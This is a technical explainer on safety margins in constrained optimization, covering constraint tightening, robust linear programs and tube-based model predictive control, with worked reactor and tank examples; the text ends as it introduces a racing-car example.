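# Safety Margins in Constrained Optimization: Tightened Constraints, Lowered Cost Limits and Barrier Penalties

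## Why optimizers end up at the limit, and what a safety margin does

Constrained optimization is the search for the decision that performs best by some measure while respecting one or more limits. Engineers use it to design wings and satellites and to run chemical plants, and machine-learning researchers use it to train controllers that must keep damage or cost down. The optimizer, usually a program, carries out the search. When a limit protects people or equipment, the optimizer normally works with an estimate of that limit, which contains some error. A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the decision and the estimated limit, meant to absorb the error. Process engineers call this gap back-off. According to Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020), the simplest way to run a plant whose best operating point lies on a limit is to hold the plant at that limit, possibly less some back-off.

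### A reactor with a temperature limit

A cooled tank makes a chemical product in batches, and the operator chooses only the temperature set point, x, in kelvin. A hotter reaction runs faster, so a batch of fixed length yields more. Suppose that near the top of the range each extra kelvin adds 2 kg of product. Above 420 K the reaction may run away, giving off heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it. The 2 kg figure is illustrative, but the setting is standard. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) maximizes the product of a simulated reactor while keeping its temperature below 420 K for safety. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) assumes, as this example does, that the reaction speeds up with temperature, with the reactants depleting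 strictly faster as it rises.

The temperature that has to stay below 420 K is that of the hottest spot in the tank, T(x). The true constraint is therefore

g(x) = T(x) − 420 ≤ 0,

and a positive g is a violation. The optimizer does not have T(x). It has a model, and the model in this example treats the tank as perfectly mixed, with every part of it at the set point. That gives the model constraint

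ĝ(x) = x − 420 ≤ 0.

The residual is the difference between the true constraint and the model constraint, r(x) = g(x) − ĝ(x), which here equals T(x) − x. A positive residual means the model is too lenient. If the set point is 418 K and the hottest spot reaches 421 K, the residual is 3 K, and the set point satisfies the model constraint but violates the true one. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) gives an example in which two methods violate the plant's true constraint once on the way to the optimum, even though they update their model after every step and apply only points that the updated model permits.

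Slack is the distance left between a decision and a limit. At a set point of 415 K the model slack, −ĝ(x), is 5 K; if the hottest spot is then at 418 K, the true slack, −g(x), is only 2 K. The margin, m, is an amount that the engineer adds to the model constraint, so that the optimizer must satisfy

ĝ(x) + m ≤ 0.

With m = 5, the highest permitted set point drops from 420 to 415 K, and the decisions that remain form the tightened set. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) justifies this kind of tightening by several sources of error: the model's constraints may differ from the plant's, the plant's state may not change as the model predicts, external disturbances affect the plant, and the controller's estimate of the current state is slightly inaccurate.

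### Why the best decision usually has no slack

In the reactor without a margin, 415 K cannot be the optimum, because a set point of 416 K yields 2 kg more and is still allowed in the model. The same argument rules out every other set point below 420 K. At 420 K, the limit prevents any further improvement. The argument holds for any number of variables. If a decision has slack in every constraint and some small step would improve performance, the optimizer can take that step.

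A constraint with zero slack at the optimum, which therefore determines the solution, is an active constraint. Each active constraint has a multiplier, λ, the performance that one would gain per unit by which the constraint loosens. Economists call it the shadow price. For one decision and one constraint, with performance f(x), the standard first-order conditions for an optimum are

f′(x) = λ ĝ′(x), λ ≥ 0, λ ĝ(x) = 0.

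In the reactor, f′ is 2 kg per kelvin and ĝ′ is 1, so λ is 2 kg per kelvin. To a first approximation, λ is also the output lost per kelvin of margin, so a 5 K margin loses about 10 kg a batch. Under the last condition, either the slack is zero, or the multiplier is zero and moving the limit slightly would change nothing.

The second possibility is an interior optimum. *Self-optimizing control Theory* (Skogestad, 2025) compares two runners who both want the shortest time. A sprinter over 100 metres runs at maximum power throughout, while a marathon runner does best at some power below the maximum. The reactor would also have an interior optimum if heat began to destroy the product. If output peaked at 400 K, the optimizer would stop there, 20 K below the limit, and a margin of up to 20 K would not change the temperature or reduce output.

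Real problems often have their optimum at a limit, as the sprint does. In chemical plants the economic optimum "generally lies at the intersection of constraints", according to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* (Soliman, Swartz and Baker, 2008). *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (Tian, Zuniga and colleagues, 2024) examined nine engineering design problems, including a pressure vessel, a speed reducer and a cantilever beam, and found at least one active constraint at the optimum of each. Its explanation is the one above in physical terms: a designer who wants a light wing keeps removing material until the wing is about to break. But the paper cautions that these limits are physical, and that the optimum may well lie in the interior when a person has imposed the limit. A rule such as "stay below 420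 K" is an imposed limit, so whoever sets a margin has to check that the constraint is active.

An optimum on the boundary need not touch every limit. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, maximized the working life of one of two telecommunication satellites that share a launcher. Two of the five upper limits were active at the optimum, the limits on the first satellite's climb time to its orbit and on its propellant load. The limit on launch mass and both limits on the second satellite had slack.

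### What an error does at zero slack

Since g(x) = ĝ(x) + r(x), a decision is safe exactly when

r(x) ≤ −ĝ(x),

that is, when the residual is no larger than the model slack. A set point of 415 K stays safe under any residual up to 5 K. At 420 K no positive residual is harmless, however small. The same model error can thus be irrelevant at one decision and decisive at another, and the optimizer, for the reasons just given, tends to return a decision of the vulnerable kind.

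If the error is as likely to be positive as negative, a decision with zero slack violates the true constraint about half the time. This holds whether the typical error is a tenth of a kelvin or ten kelvin, because the size of the error affects only how bad the violation is. *Robust Linear Optimization*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, gives a small example in which a company extracts a drug's active agent from purchased raw material. The most profitable production plan uses all of the agent that the material nominally contains. If the real content is equally likely to be 2% above or 2% below the nominal figure, the plan is infeasible with probability 0.5. When it fails, output falls by 2% and profit by 21%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report much worse fragility in some larger problems.

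The satellite study shows this most clearly. Sapin and colleagues assigned normally distributed errors to 18 uncertain quantities, such as engine efficiency and the accuracy of the propellant gauge, and estimated how often the optimal design would break each limit. It broke the two active limits in 50.45% and 50.30% of cases and never broke the three slack ones. Both satellites had a limit on orbit-raising time, and the relative spread in that time was nearly the same for each (1.28% and 1.29%). Only the first satellite exceeded its limit, in about half of cases, because the second had slack.

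The 50% violation rate applies to one limit, checked once, with an unbiased model. A model that is conservative on average lowers the rate. Having several active limits raises the chance of breaking at least one. The satellite's two active limits, for example, depend on almost separate sources of error, so a design with no margin would break at least one of them roughly three times in four. The rate also rises when a limit must hold throughout a process, because error can cause a violation at any point. Pan and colleagues remark that a controller which meets its constraints only in expectation will, "loosely speaking", violate them 50% of the time. In their simulated reactor, the benchmark controller, which re-optimizes its plan against a nominal model at each step, violated the limits in 66% of batches. Their learned controller exceeded 420 K in 41% of batches without a margin and in 9%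 with one.

### The condition a margin must meet

Write x* for the returned decision, the particular x that the optimizer outputs once the margin is in place. The tightened constraint guarantees that ĝ(x*) ≤ −m, and therefore

g(x*) = ĝ(x*) + r(x*) ≤ r(x*) − m.

The decision x* is safe if the margin m is at least as large as the residual r(x*). When the tightened constraint holds with equality at x*, as it usually does, this condition is also necessary, so a smaller margin means a violation. The rest of margin sizing is about meeting this condition without knowing r(x*).

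In the satellite example, Sapin and colleagues added margins to the two active limits in multiples of each quantity's standard deviation. A margin of one standard deviation cut the failure rates from about 50% to 17.70% and 16.39%, two cut them to 1.46% and 1.89%, and three cut them to zero or near zero. These rates are close to the chances that a normally distributed error exceeds one, two or three standard deviations, as expected if failures occur when the residual is larger than the margin.

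The difficult words in the condition are "at x*". Engineers usually judge a model by its average error over many test points, and a good average says little about the one point that the optimizer picks. Suppose the reactor's residual is

r(x) = (x − 400)/5

for set points between 380 and 420 K. The model is then 4 K too cautious at the bottom of the range, correct in the middle and 4 K too lenient at the top. Its average error is zero. It also sorts set points into safe and unsafe correctly over 92% of the range, because the only ones it wrongly permits lie above 416.7 K. Somebody who tested the model at randomly drawn set points would be fairly satisfied with it. The optimizer, however, goes straight to 420 K, where the hottest spot reaches 424 K.

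What margin would have been enough? The answer is less than 4 K, because the margin itself moves the returned decision. With margin m the optimizer returns 420 − m, where the residual is (20 − m)/5, and the condition becomes

m ≥ (20 − m)/5, or m ≥ 3⅓ K.

Backing off helps here both by adding slack and by moving the solution to a region where the model is more accurate. The second benefit comes from the shape of this residual and isn't guaranteed in other problems. A margin can also move the optimizer to a very different solution. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required their production plan to hold at the worst content of either raw material, the best plan switched from one material to the other, whose content varied by only 0.5%. An error measured at the old plan would not have applied to the new one.

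The problem is worse if the plant has always run at moderate temperatures, because there are then few measurements near 420 K. An optimizer that compares many candidates also tends to favour those that look better than they are because of the error. Similarly, the learned policies in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) select actions whose value the learner has overestimated.

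### Decisions made one after another

So far the operator has chosen one set point per batch. Many systems act repeatedly, and for these the optimizer chooses a policy, a rule that maps the system's current state to an action. A policy for the reactor would adjust the feed and cooling at intervals, based on the current temperature and composition.

Choosing a policy under a safety limit is usually modeled as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), each action in each state has a reward and a cost, and the best policy maximizes expected cumulative reward while keeping expected cumulative cost at or below a cost limit, d. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not forbid individual violations, as the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* points out. For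 example, if an overheated batch has a cost of 1 and d is 0.05, a policy that overheats one batch in twenty complies.

A safety filter checks each proposed action against a model and blocks or alters any action that would take the system out of the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor that judges the action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for switching between them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the least restrictive kind, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set in which it can be kept safe.

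Neither construction removes the tendency to operate at the limit. If a CMDP policy can earn more reward by incurring more cost, the best policy incurs cost right up to the limit d, so any underestimate of its cost means it exceeds d. A least restrictive filter lets the task controller drive the system to the boundary of the safe set repeatedly, so the filter intervenes where there is no slack to absorb an error in its model.

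Margins for these problems take three forms. A shrunken set removes the decisions or states closest to the model's limit. For example, requiring ĝ(x) + m ≤ 0 removes set points above 415 K. A lowered cost limit makes a learning agent train against d − m instead of d, so its real expected cost can exceed the estimate by m before it passes the true limit. A barrier penalty subtracts a term with weight η from the objective. This term grows without bound as the slack goes to zero, so each of the last few kelvin adds 2 kg of product but loses more than that in penalty.

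## Finding which limits bind and how much error they tolerate

A large problem can have hundreds of limits, and adding a margin to a limit has no effect if the optimizer never comes near it. An engineer can find which limits need margins by solving the problem without any, then checking which limits the solution would violate if the data were slightly wrong. This perturbation test requires only the model and a realistic estimate of how precise its numbers are.

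### The perturbation test

The engineer runs the optimizer with every margin set to zero and records the model slack and multiplier of each constraint at the solution. The engineer then keeps the active constraints and any others whose slack is smaller than the possible model error. For example, a constraint with 1 K of slack could be violated if the model can be wrong by 5 K.

The engineer then lists the numbers in the model that may be wrong, with a plausible range for each. Nemirovski (2012), in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, names three common sources of error: forecasts, such as future demand; measurements, such as the content of a raw material; and decisions that the plant does not carry out exactly as computed. Nemirovski shows that this last error has the same effect as an error in the constraint itself. For example, if the reactor's controller holds the set point only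 to within 0.5 K, the result is the same as if it held it exactly and the limit lay somewhere between 419.5 and 420.5 K.

The engineer next draws random values for all the uncertain numbers and recomputes every constraint at the decision already found. Solving the problem again for each draw would show how the best decision changes with the data, but not whether the chosen one is safe. Over 1,000 draws, for example, the engineer records how often each constraint fails, by how much it typically fails, and the largest violation. For a linear constraint, the engineer can also compute the exact worst case by setting each uncertain coefficient to whichever end of its range is worse for the constraint. This check is useful because a constraint that holds in all 1,000 random draws could still fail in up to about 0.3% of cases.

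| Slack without a margin | Result of the perturbations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | No violation, even in the worst case | The constraint needs no margin at this solution |
| Positive | Some violations | It needs a margin although it is not active |
| Zero | Violations in about half the draws, small compared with the limit | It needs a margin about as large as the worst violation |
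| Zero | Violations comparable to the limit or larger | Large terms probably cancel in the constraint, and a margin of a few percent of the limit will not help |
| Zero | No violations | It has no uncertain numbers, or they multiply variables that are zero at this solution |

The multiplier approximates how much a margin would worsen the objective, but it doesn't determine whether the constraint needs one. Suppose the reactor's output peaked at exactly the 420 K limit. The constraint would have zero slack and a multiplier of zero. A small margin would barely reduce output, but without one, any positive residual would violate the limit.

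After adding margins, the engineer has to re-solve the problem and repeat the test, because a constraint that had slack may now be active.

The test covers only the errors that somebody thought to include. Perturbing the reactor's set point by up to 0.5 K would produce violations in half the draws, none of them larger than 0.5 K. But in the earlier example, the hottest spot was 4 K above the limit because the model assumed the tank was perfectly mixed, and it was not. No coefficient in the model represents that assumption, so perturbing the coefficients would not reveal the error. The violations the test finds are therefore a starting point for the margin, and the engineer has to allow separately for errors in the form of the model.

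### How often to expect an active limit

In a linear program, where the objective and constraints are all linear, the optimum always lies on the boundary unless the objective is constant. A step in the improving direction helps equally everywhere, so only a constraint can stop the optimizer. It usually stops at a corner, where many constraints are active at once.

For nonlinear problems the question is empirical, and the evidence is thinner. Tian and colleagues studied nine engineering problems, ranging from a truss with 2 design variables to a cantilever beam with 30, and all nine had an active constraint at the optimum. Where the true optimum was unknown, the researchers used the best design that an evolutionary search algorithm found in millions of evaluations, so the finding in those cases is about a design that may not be optimal. The nine make up most of the problems of their type in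 an existing collection of real-world test problems, so Tian and colleagues probably did not pick them for the result. But they are all mechanical designs with physical limits. Even if they were a random sample of some wider class, nine out of nine would be compatible with only about 72% of that class having an active constraint. It is reasonable to expect an active limit, and solving the problem once without margins will show whether there is one.

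### Ninety linear programs

The best-known application of the perturbation test is Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000). They used 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs for testing algorithms. Each constraint in a linear program compares a weighted sum of the variables with a fixed number, called the right-hand side.

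In *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) describe how they used the form of the numbers to decide which coefficients were uncertain. They treated a coefficient in an inequality as exact if it equalled a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, as 1 and 0.25 do, since such numbers probably reflect the structure of the problem. They also treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact. They counted all other coefficients as uncertain, arguing that a number like 8.598819 probably describes some device or process and that nobody is likely to know it to more than three or four digits.

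They then randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01% and checked the solution that CPLEX, a commercial solver, had found for the original numbers. In 13 of the 90 problems, that solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, add that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in one of them, PILOT4.

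The rule for choosing uncertain coefficients is rough. A unit conversion factor can have many digits and still be exact, while a coefficient of 0.9 may be a guess. Exempting equalities makes practical sense because an equality has no safe side to which a margin could move the solution, but it also means that the study did not count failures caused by errors in those coefficients. Measuring a violation as a percentage of the right-hand side is also a poor way to judge harm, since a trivial excess can be an enormous percentage of a very small right-hand side.

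Researchers use the library of 90 problems to compare algorithms, and nobody selected the problems because their limits protect people or equipment. The figure of 13 in 90 therefore doesn't estimate how many safety-critical optimizations are fragile. The study does show that ordinary problems can fail badly at error levels that practitioners tend to ignore. According to Nemirovski, the traditional practice is to ignore data errors of 0.1% or less, and the perturbations here were 0.01%. The 2002 survey also describes an antenna and a truss that are similarly fragile.

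### Why a 0.1% error can exceed the limit itself

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal and colleagues print constraint 372 in full, which requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387405, together with the solution. Only eight of the 28 variables are nonzero in the solution. One has a coefficient of exactly 1 and contributes +104,958.3. The other seven have negative, uncertain coefficients and together contribute −104,934.9. The sum is 23.4, so the constraint is active.

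Now let each uncertain coefficient be wrong by up to 0.1%. In the worst case all seven errors go in the harmful direction, and the sum falls by

0.001 × 104,934.9 ≈ 104.9,

which is about 450% of the right-hand side. The error is small compared with each term, but the terms nearly cancel and their errors do not. The 2002 survey gives the perturbation behind the 450% as 0.01%, which must be a slip, since the sum above requires 0.1%, the level stated in the 2009 book. At 0.01%, constraint 372 could fail by at most 45%, so the violation of 210,000% must come from a different constraint in PILOT4.

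One might object that seven independent errors are unlikely to all be harmful at once. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore also drew 1,000 random samples, with each coefficient's error spread evenly between −0.1% and +0.1%. The constraint failed in half of them, as one would expect at zero slack, and in 18% it failed by more than 150% of the right-hand side. Independent errors partly offset each other, so their standard deviation depends on the root of the summed squares of the terms:

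(0.001/√3) × √(sum of squared terms) ≈ 35.

This is a third of the worst case but still 150% of the right-hand side. The offsetting is weak because one term, at −53,661, makes up just over half of the uncertain total. The book also reports a mean violation of 125%, which matches the coefficients only if the average covers just the samples that failed. Counting the half that did not fail as zero gives a mean of about 63%.

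An engineer can spot such constraints without drawing samples, by adding up the absolute values of the uncertain terms and dividing by the right-hand side. For constraint 372 the ratio is about 4,500, so in the worst case a relative error in the coefficients grows 4,500-fold. The ratio is high wherever a limit applies to a small difference between large quantities. Suppose the reactor's cooling must exceed the heat of reaction by at least 2 kW, and each is about 1,000 kW. If both figures are off by 0.1%, the errors can add up to 2 kW, the entire required difference. A margin of 10% of the limit would be only 0.2 kW and nearly useless, so the engineer has to size the margin from the two 1,000 kW flows instead.

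The same ratio gives the relative error a constraint can tolerate. If a constraint has slack s and the absolute values of its uncertain terms add up to S, it tolerates any relative error up to s/S. To tolerate 0.1%, constraint 372 needs a slack of 104.9, so its weighted sum would have to be about 128.3 instead of 23.4.

### What protection cost in these problems

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then re-solved the fragile problems, requiring the constraints to hold for every value of the coefficients within the assumed error. (The next section explains how to write such constraints.) They expected this to worsen the objective and were surprised by how little it did. They wrote in the original paper's abstract that the protected solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality". At an error level of 0.1%, according to their 2002 survey, the objective never worsened by more than 1%.

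Constraint 372 suggests why protection can worsen the objective so little. The slack it needs is more than four times its right-hand side, but only 0.1% of its largest term. Raising the variable in that term from 104,958 to about 105,063 would be enough, if the other constraints allow it.

According to the documentation for MOSEK, a commercial solver, there is generally no obvious way to repair a fragile solution with a small adjustment, and sometimes the whole solution has to change. An engineer should therefore add the margin to the problem and solve it again rather than adjust the old solution by hand.

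The small loss in the objective also depends on the low error level. *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization* (Roos and den Hertog, 2018) reports that in the original study, at an error level of 1%, 27 of the 90 solutions severely violated at least one constraint, and some of the protected solutions had an objective up to 10% worse. So a tenfold increase in the error raised the largest loss about tenfold. Constant multipliers would produce roughly this increase, although the two maxima need not come from the same problem. In the paper's own experiments on NETLIB problems, full protection against 1% errors worsened the objective by more than 4% in some cases. In others, no solution satisfied every constraint over the whole range of errors. A margin of the required size is then impossible, and the engineer has to get more precise data, change the design or accept protection against only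 part of the error.

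## Shrinking the safe set when the error has a known bound

If an engineer can bound the model's error, a margin can cover every possible error, so every decision left in the tightened set satisfies the true constraint. One formula gives the margin for a single decision. The margin for a sequence of decisions is harder to calculate because errors build up from step to step while the controller corrects some of them.

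### One decision with uncertain coefficients

Take a linear limit

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ c,

where each coefficient aⱼ lies between āⱼ − δⱼ and āⱼ + δⱼ. With aⱼ at the worse end of its interval, as in the perturbation test, the term aⱼxⱼ exceeds its nominal value by δⱼ|xⱼ|. If the coefficients can vary independently, the limit holds for all of their possible values exactly when

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + (δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ|) ≤ c.

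The sum in parentheses is the margin, and it equals the largest possible residual at x. For constraint 372 of PILOT4, the margin is the 104.9 computed earlier. The problem remains a linear program because the engineer can replace each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and require −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ.

This worst-case version goes back to Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). In that paper, the amounts of resources each activity uses lie somewhere in a known set, and a plan is permitted only if total use stays within the available resources for every combination of amounts from those sets.

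The margin depends on x, so the optimizer can reduce it by choosing a different decision. Suppose the reactor can run on feed A or feed B, which yield the same amount of product per kilogram, and the jacket can remove 400 kW. Each kg/h of feed A releases 2.0 ± 0.2 kW, and each kg/h of feed B releases 2.1 ± 0.02 kW. At the nominal values, A is better because it allows 200 kg/h, compared with about 190 for B. In the worst case, A allows only 400/2.2 ≈ 182 kg/h, while B allows 400/2.12 ≈ 189. The optimizer therefore switches to B, where the margin is about 4 kW, compared with 36 kW for A at its highest safe rate.

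A fixed margin of 36 kW would also be safe for either feed, but it would cut B to 173 kg/h. The optimizer would then choose A and lose about 7 kg/h for no gain in safety. So when the error's size depends on the decision, the margin is worth writing as a formula in x rather than as a single number.

The formula assumes that all the coefficients can take their worst values at once. If the errors are random and independent, and the engineer accepts a small probability of violating the constraint, a smaller margin may be enough.

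### Planning ahead with model predictive control

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller measures the system's state, computes the best sequence of inputs over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), and applies only the first input. It repeats this at every step. The limits apply to every predicted state and input, so the controller solves a constrained optimization problem each time.

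If the best plan runs along a limit, a small disturbance can push the state across it. There may then be no plan from the new state that satisfies the limits. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, describe this combination of limits and disturbances as a well-known cause of infeasibility and instability. They addressed it by tightening the limits inside the controller.

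### How tube-based tightening works

The method needs a model of how disturbances enter the system. The usual one, which Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022), in *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, also use, is linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w.

Here x is the current state, x⁺ the state one step later and u the input. A and B are known matrices, and the disturbance w can take any value in a known bounded set W.

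The controller makes a nominal plan, as if there were no disturbance. The planned states z and inputs v follow z⁺ = Az + Bv, starting from the measured state.

**The error.** The real state will drift away from the plan, so the design includes a feedback correction, u = v + K(x − z), where K is a fixed gain. Writing e = x − z and subtracting the plan from the model gives

e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

Neither z nor v appears in this equation, so the engineer can calculate, before the controller plans anything, how large the error may become.

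The error is zero at the start. After one step it can be anything in W, and after two steps it can be (A + BK) times any such error, plus another disturbance. Repeating this gives a set of possible errors for each step of the horizon, written E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on. Adding each set to the planned state at that step gives a tube that contains the real trajectory as long as every disturbance is in W. If K makes A + BK stable, errors die out when no new disturbances arrive, and the sets approach a finite size.

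**The tightened limits.** For a state limit h·x ≤ c, the planned state i steps ahead must satisfy

h·z ≤ c − mᵢ, where mᵢ is the largest value of h·e over all e in Eᵢ.

Subtracting a set from the limits means finding one worst case for each limit. Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, compute each worst case with a small linear program. The input limits shrink too, because the real input differs from the planned one by the correction Ke, and the engineer has to reserve enough of the input range for the largest correction.

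The plan covers only N steps but the system keeps running, so a plan could satisfy the limits at every step and still lead to a violation soon after. The last planned state must therefore lie in a terminal set, where a simple feedback rule satisfies the tightened limits and keeps the state inside the set from then on.

These pieces also ensure that the controller can always find a next plan, a property called recursive feasibility. One step later, the measured state differs from the predicted one by w. The controller could take its old plan, drop the first input, add the feedback response to w, and append one input from the terminal rule. A point that was i + 1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, so its margin falls from mᵢ₊₁ to mᵢ. Parsi and colleagues show that this decrease equals the most that one disturbance can move the point toward the limit. The corrected plan therefore satisfies the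 limits, and the terminal set covers its last step. The optimizer can use this plan, though it may find a better one.

### A tank with a level limit

A one-dimensional case shows the sizes involved. Let x be the level in a feed tank, in metres above or below its target, with the limit |x| ≤ 1. At each step a pump changes the level by u, with |u| ≤ 0.5, and unmeasured flows change it by w, with |w| ≤ 0.1. The model is x⁺ = x + u + w. With a gain of K = −0.5, the pump corrects half the error at each step, and the error follows

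e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

The tube's radius at each step is 0.1 plus half the previous radius. Its first three values are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and it tends to 0.2, the solution of r = 0.5r + 0.1. Without feedback, the error follows e⁺ = e + w, so the radius grows by 0.1 at every step.

| Steps ahead | Tube radius | Level limit | Pump limit | Radius without feedback | Level limit without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
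| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.4125 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Long run | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | No bound | None |

With feedback in the plan, the planned level can be up to 0.8 m from the target however long the horizon is. Without feedback, the planned level ten steps ahead would have to be exactly on target, and the tightened set would be empty from the eleventh step on. These margins are larger than the real tank needs, because a plan without feedback leaves out the controller's later corrections. The controller measures the level again at every step and can correct errors before they build up.

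The largest error is 0.2 and the gain is 0.5, so the engineer must reserve 0.1 of the pump's range of 0.5 for the correction. In this tank, every gain between 0 and 1 in size needs the same reserve in the long run, because if the disturbance adds 0.1 at each step, the pump eventually has to remove 0.1 at each step. A gain of 1 is therefore best, since it shrinks the tube's radius to 0.1. A larger gain overcorrects. At 1.5, the radius is 0.2 again and the correction takes 0.3 of the pump's range.

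The trade-off is more gradual if the system returns toward its target on its own. Suppose a drain brings the level a fifth of the way back at each step, so that x⁺ = 0.8x + u + w. Without feedback, the radius settles at 0.5 and the pump needs no reserve. A gain of 0.3 cuts the radius to 0.2 and reserves 0.06 of the pump's range, and a gain of 0.8 cuts it to 0.1 and reserves 0.08. The best gain depends on whether tightening the level limit or the pump limit reduces performance more, which the multipliers of the two limits indicate.

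Choosing the gain is harder with many states and inputs. Parsi and colleagues let an optimizer choose the feedback before operation begins, to minimize the combined tightening of all the limits. In simulations of two mass-spring systems, their controller could usually start safely from more states than one with a standard gain, and the two controllers' running costs were within 0.5% of each other where they were compared. In one case, however, minimizing the combined tightening reduced the number of usable starting states, so the combined tightening is evidently only a rough guide to how many starting states remain usable. They fixed this problem by also requiring that no single margin exceed its value under the standard gain.

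### What the guarantee assumes

Chisci and colleagues guarantee that, in their version of the method, the limits hold under every admissible disturbance if the problem has a solution at the initial state. This guarantee is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is whether the real system meets the assumptions.

The first assumption is that w stays in W at every step. If the unmeasured flows in the tank can reach 0.12 instead of 0.1, the long-run radius is 0.24, and a planned level of 0.8 can become a real level of 1.04. The tube scales in proportion to the bound, so a bound that is 20% too low makes the margin 20% too low. The proof takes the bound as given, so the engineer has to choose it some other way. The largest disturbance in a month of data may be smaller than the largest possible one, so some engineers resize the tube based on measured mismatch.

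The second assumption is that the model is linear, that A and B are known exactly, and that all remaining error enters as w. A late actuator response, or a nonlinearity outside the range the engineer considered, breaks this assumption even if no disturbance is unusually large. An engineer can sometimes treat such effects as part of w, but has to show that their combined size stays within W.

The controller must also know the state or, in the case Lorenzetti and Pavone cover, estimate it from noisy measurements. The tube then has to contain the estimation error as well as the tracking error, which requires a bound on the measurement noise. Their guarantee also requires the initial error to lie inside the tube. The proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts, so if a limit could be violated between steps, the controller needs shorter steps or some extra margin.

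When A and B are not known exactly, the margin again depends on the plan, as it did for a single decision. An error in A multiplies the state and an error in B multiplies the input, so larger planned states and inputs produce larger errors. In *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* (2022), Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues compute bounds on these effects in advance and let the controller evaluate the resulting margin for each plan it considers. In their simulated example, this method was 3 to 20 times faster during operation than an earlier tube method, and the set of starting states it could handle was about 4% larger.

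Suppose the tank's level also changes by an unmodeled amount of up to 5% of its distance from the target at each step. The simple treatment adds the worst case, 0.05, to the disturbance bound. The radius becomes 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the level limit falls to 0.7. With a margin that depends on the plan, the long-run radius around a planned level z is

r = (0.1 + 0.05|z|)/0.45.

This is 0.3 for a plan that stays at 0.7, but only 0.22 for one that stays on target. The more detailed calculation therefore does not help a plan that stays at the limit, but it does help one that approaches the limit only briefly, because the tube is still small when the plan gets there.

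### Fixed, growing and state-dependent tubes

The tube in the table grows along the horizon, as in the work of Chisci and colleagues. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) introduced a version in which the tube has the same size at every step. This version uses a set that the error never leaves once inside, which for the tank is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The optimizer can start the plan at a point other than the measured state, as long as the measured state lies inside the tube around that point.

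A fixed tube needs only one set of tightened limits, 0.8 for the level and 0.4 for the pump. But it applies the full long-run margin even to the first step, when little error can have built up. Parsi and colleagues cite a comparison in which a growing tube performed slightly better. With either tube, the controller solves a problem about as large as it would without margins, because the engineer computes the sets in advance.

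Neither version is efficient when the error bound itself varies a lot. Air resistance, for example, grows with the square of speed, so an error in the drag coefficient hardly affects a slow drone but matters for a fast one. Lopez, Slotine and How (2019), in *Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems*, make the tube's size Φ a variable in the optimization, governed by

dΦ/dt = −αΦ + Δ(x) + D + η.

The number α measures how strongly the feedback reacts, Δ(x) bounds the model error in state x, D bounds the external disturbance, and η is a small design constant. If all four stay constant, Φ settles at (Δ + D + η)/α. The optimizer can therefore shrink the tube by making the feedback stronger or moving to states where the model is more accurate.

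Lopez and colleagues tested both options in simulation on a vehicle that had to travel 25 m past five obstacles. In one test the optimizer could vary α between 0.5 and 4 rad/s, which changes the settled size of the tube by up to a factor of eight. It used strong feedback in a narrow gap and weak feedback in the open. Weak feedback has advantages where space allows, because strong feedback also reacts to measurement noise. In 1,000 simulated runs with random disturbances, the vehicle stayed inside the changing tube.

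Another test held α constant and let Δ depend on speed. The optimizer slowed the vehicle near obstacles, where the tube had to be narrow, and sped it up between them. When a constant worst-case bound replaced the speed-dependent one, the optimizer found no feasible path from the same initial guess. The problem is nonconvex, so this doesn't prove that no path existed, but it shows how too crude a margin can make a solvable task look impossible.

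### A racing car near the limit of grip

Racing is a demanding case for such a tube because a car on a fast lap is close to the limit of its tyres in every corner, and its behaviour near that limit is strongly nonlinear. In *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026) built a tube for racing whose size changes with the car's state.

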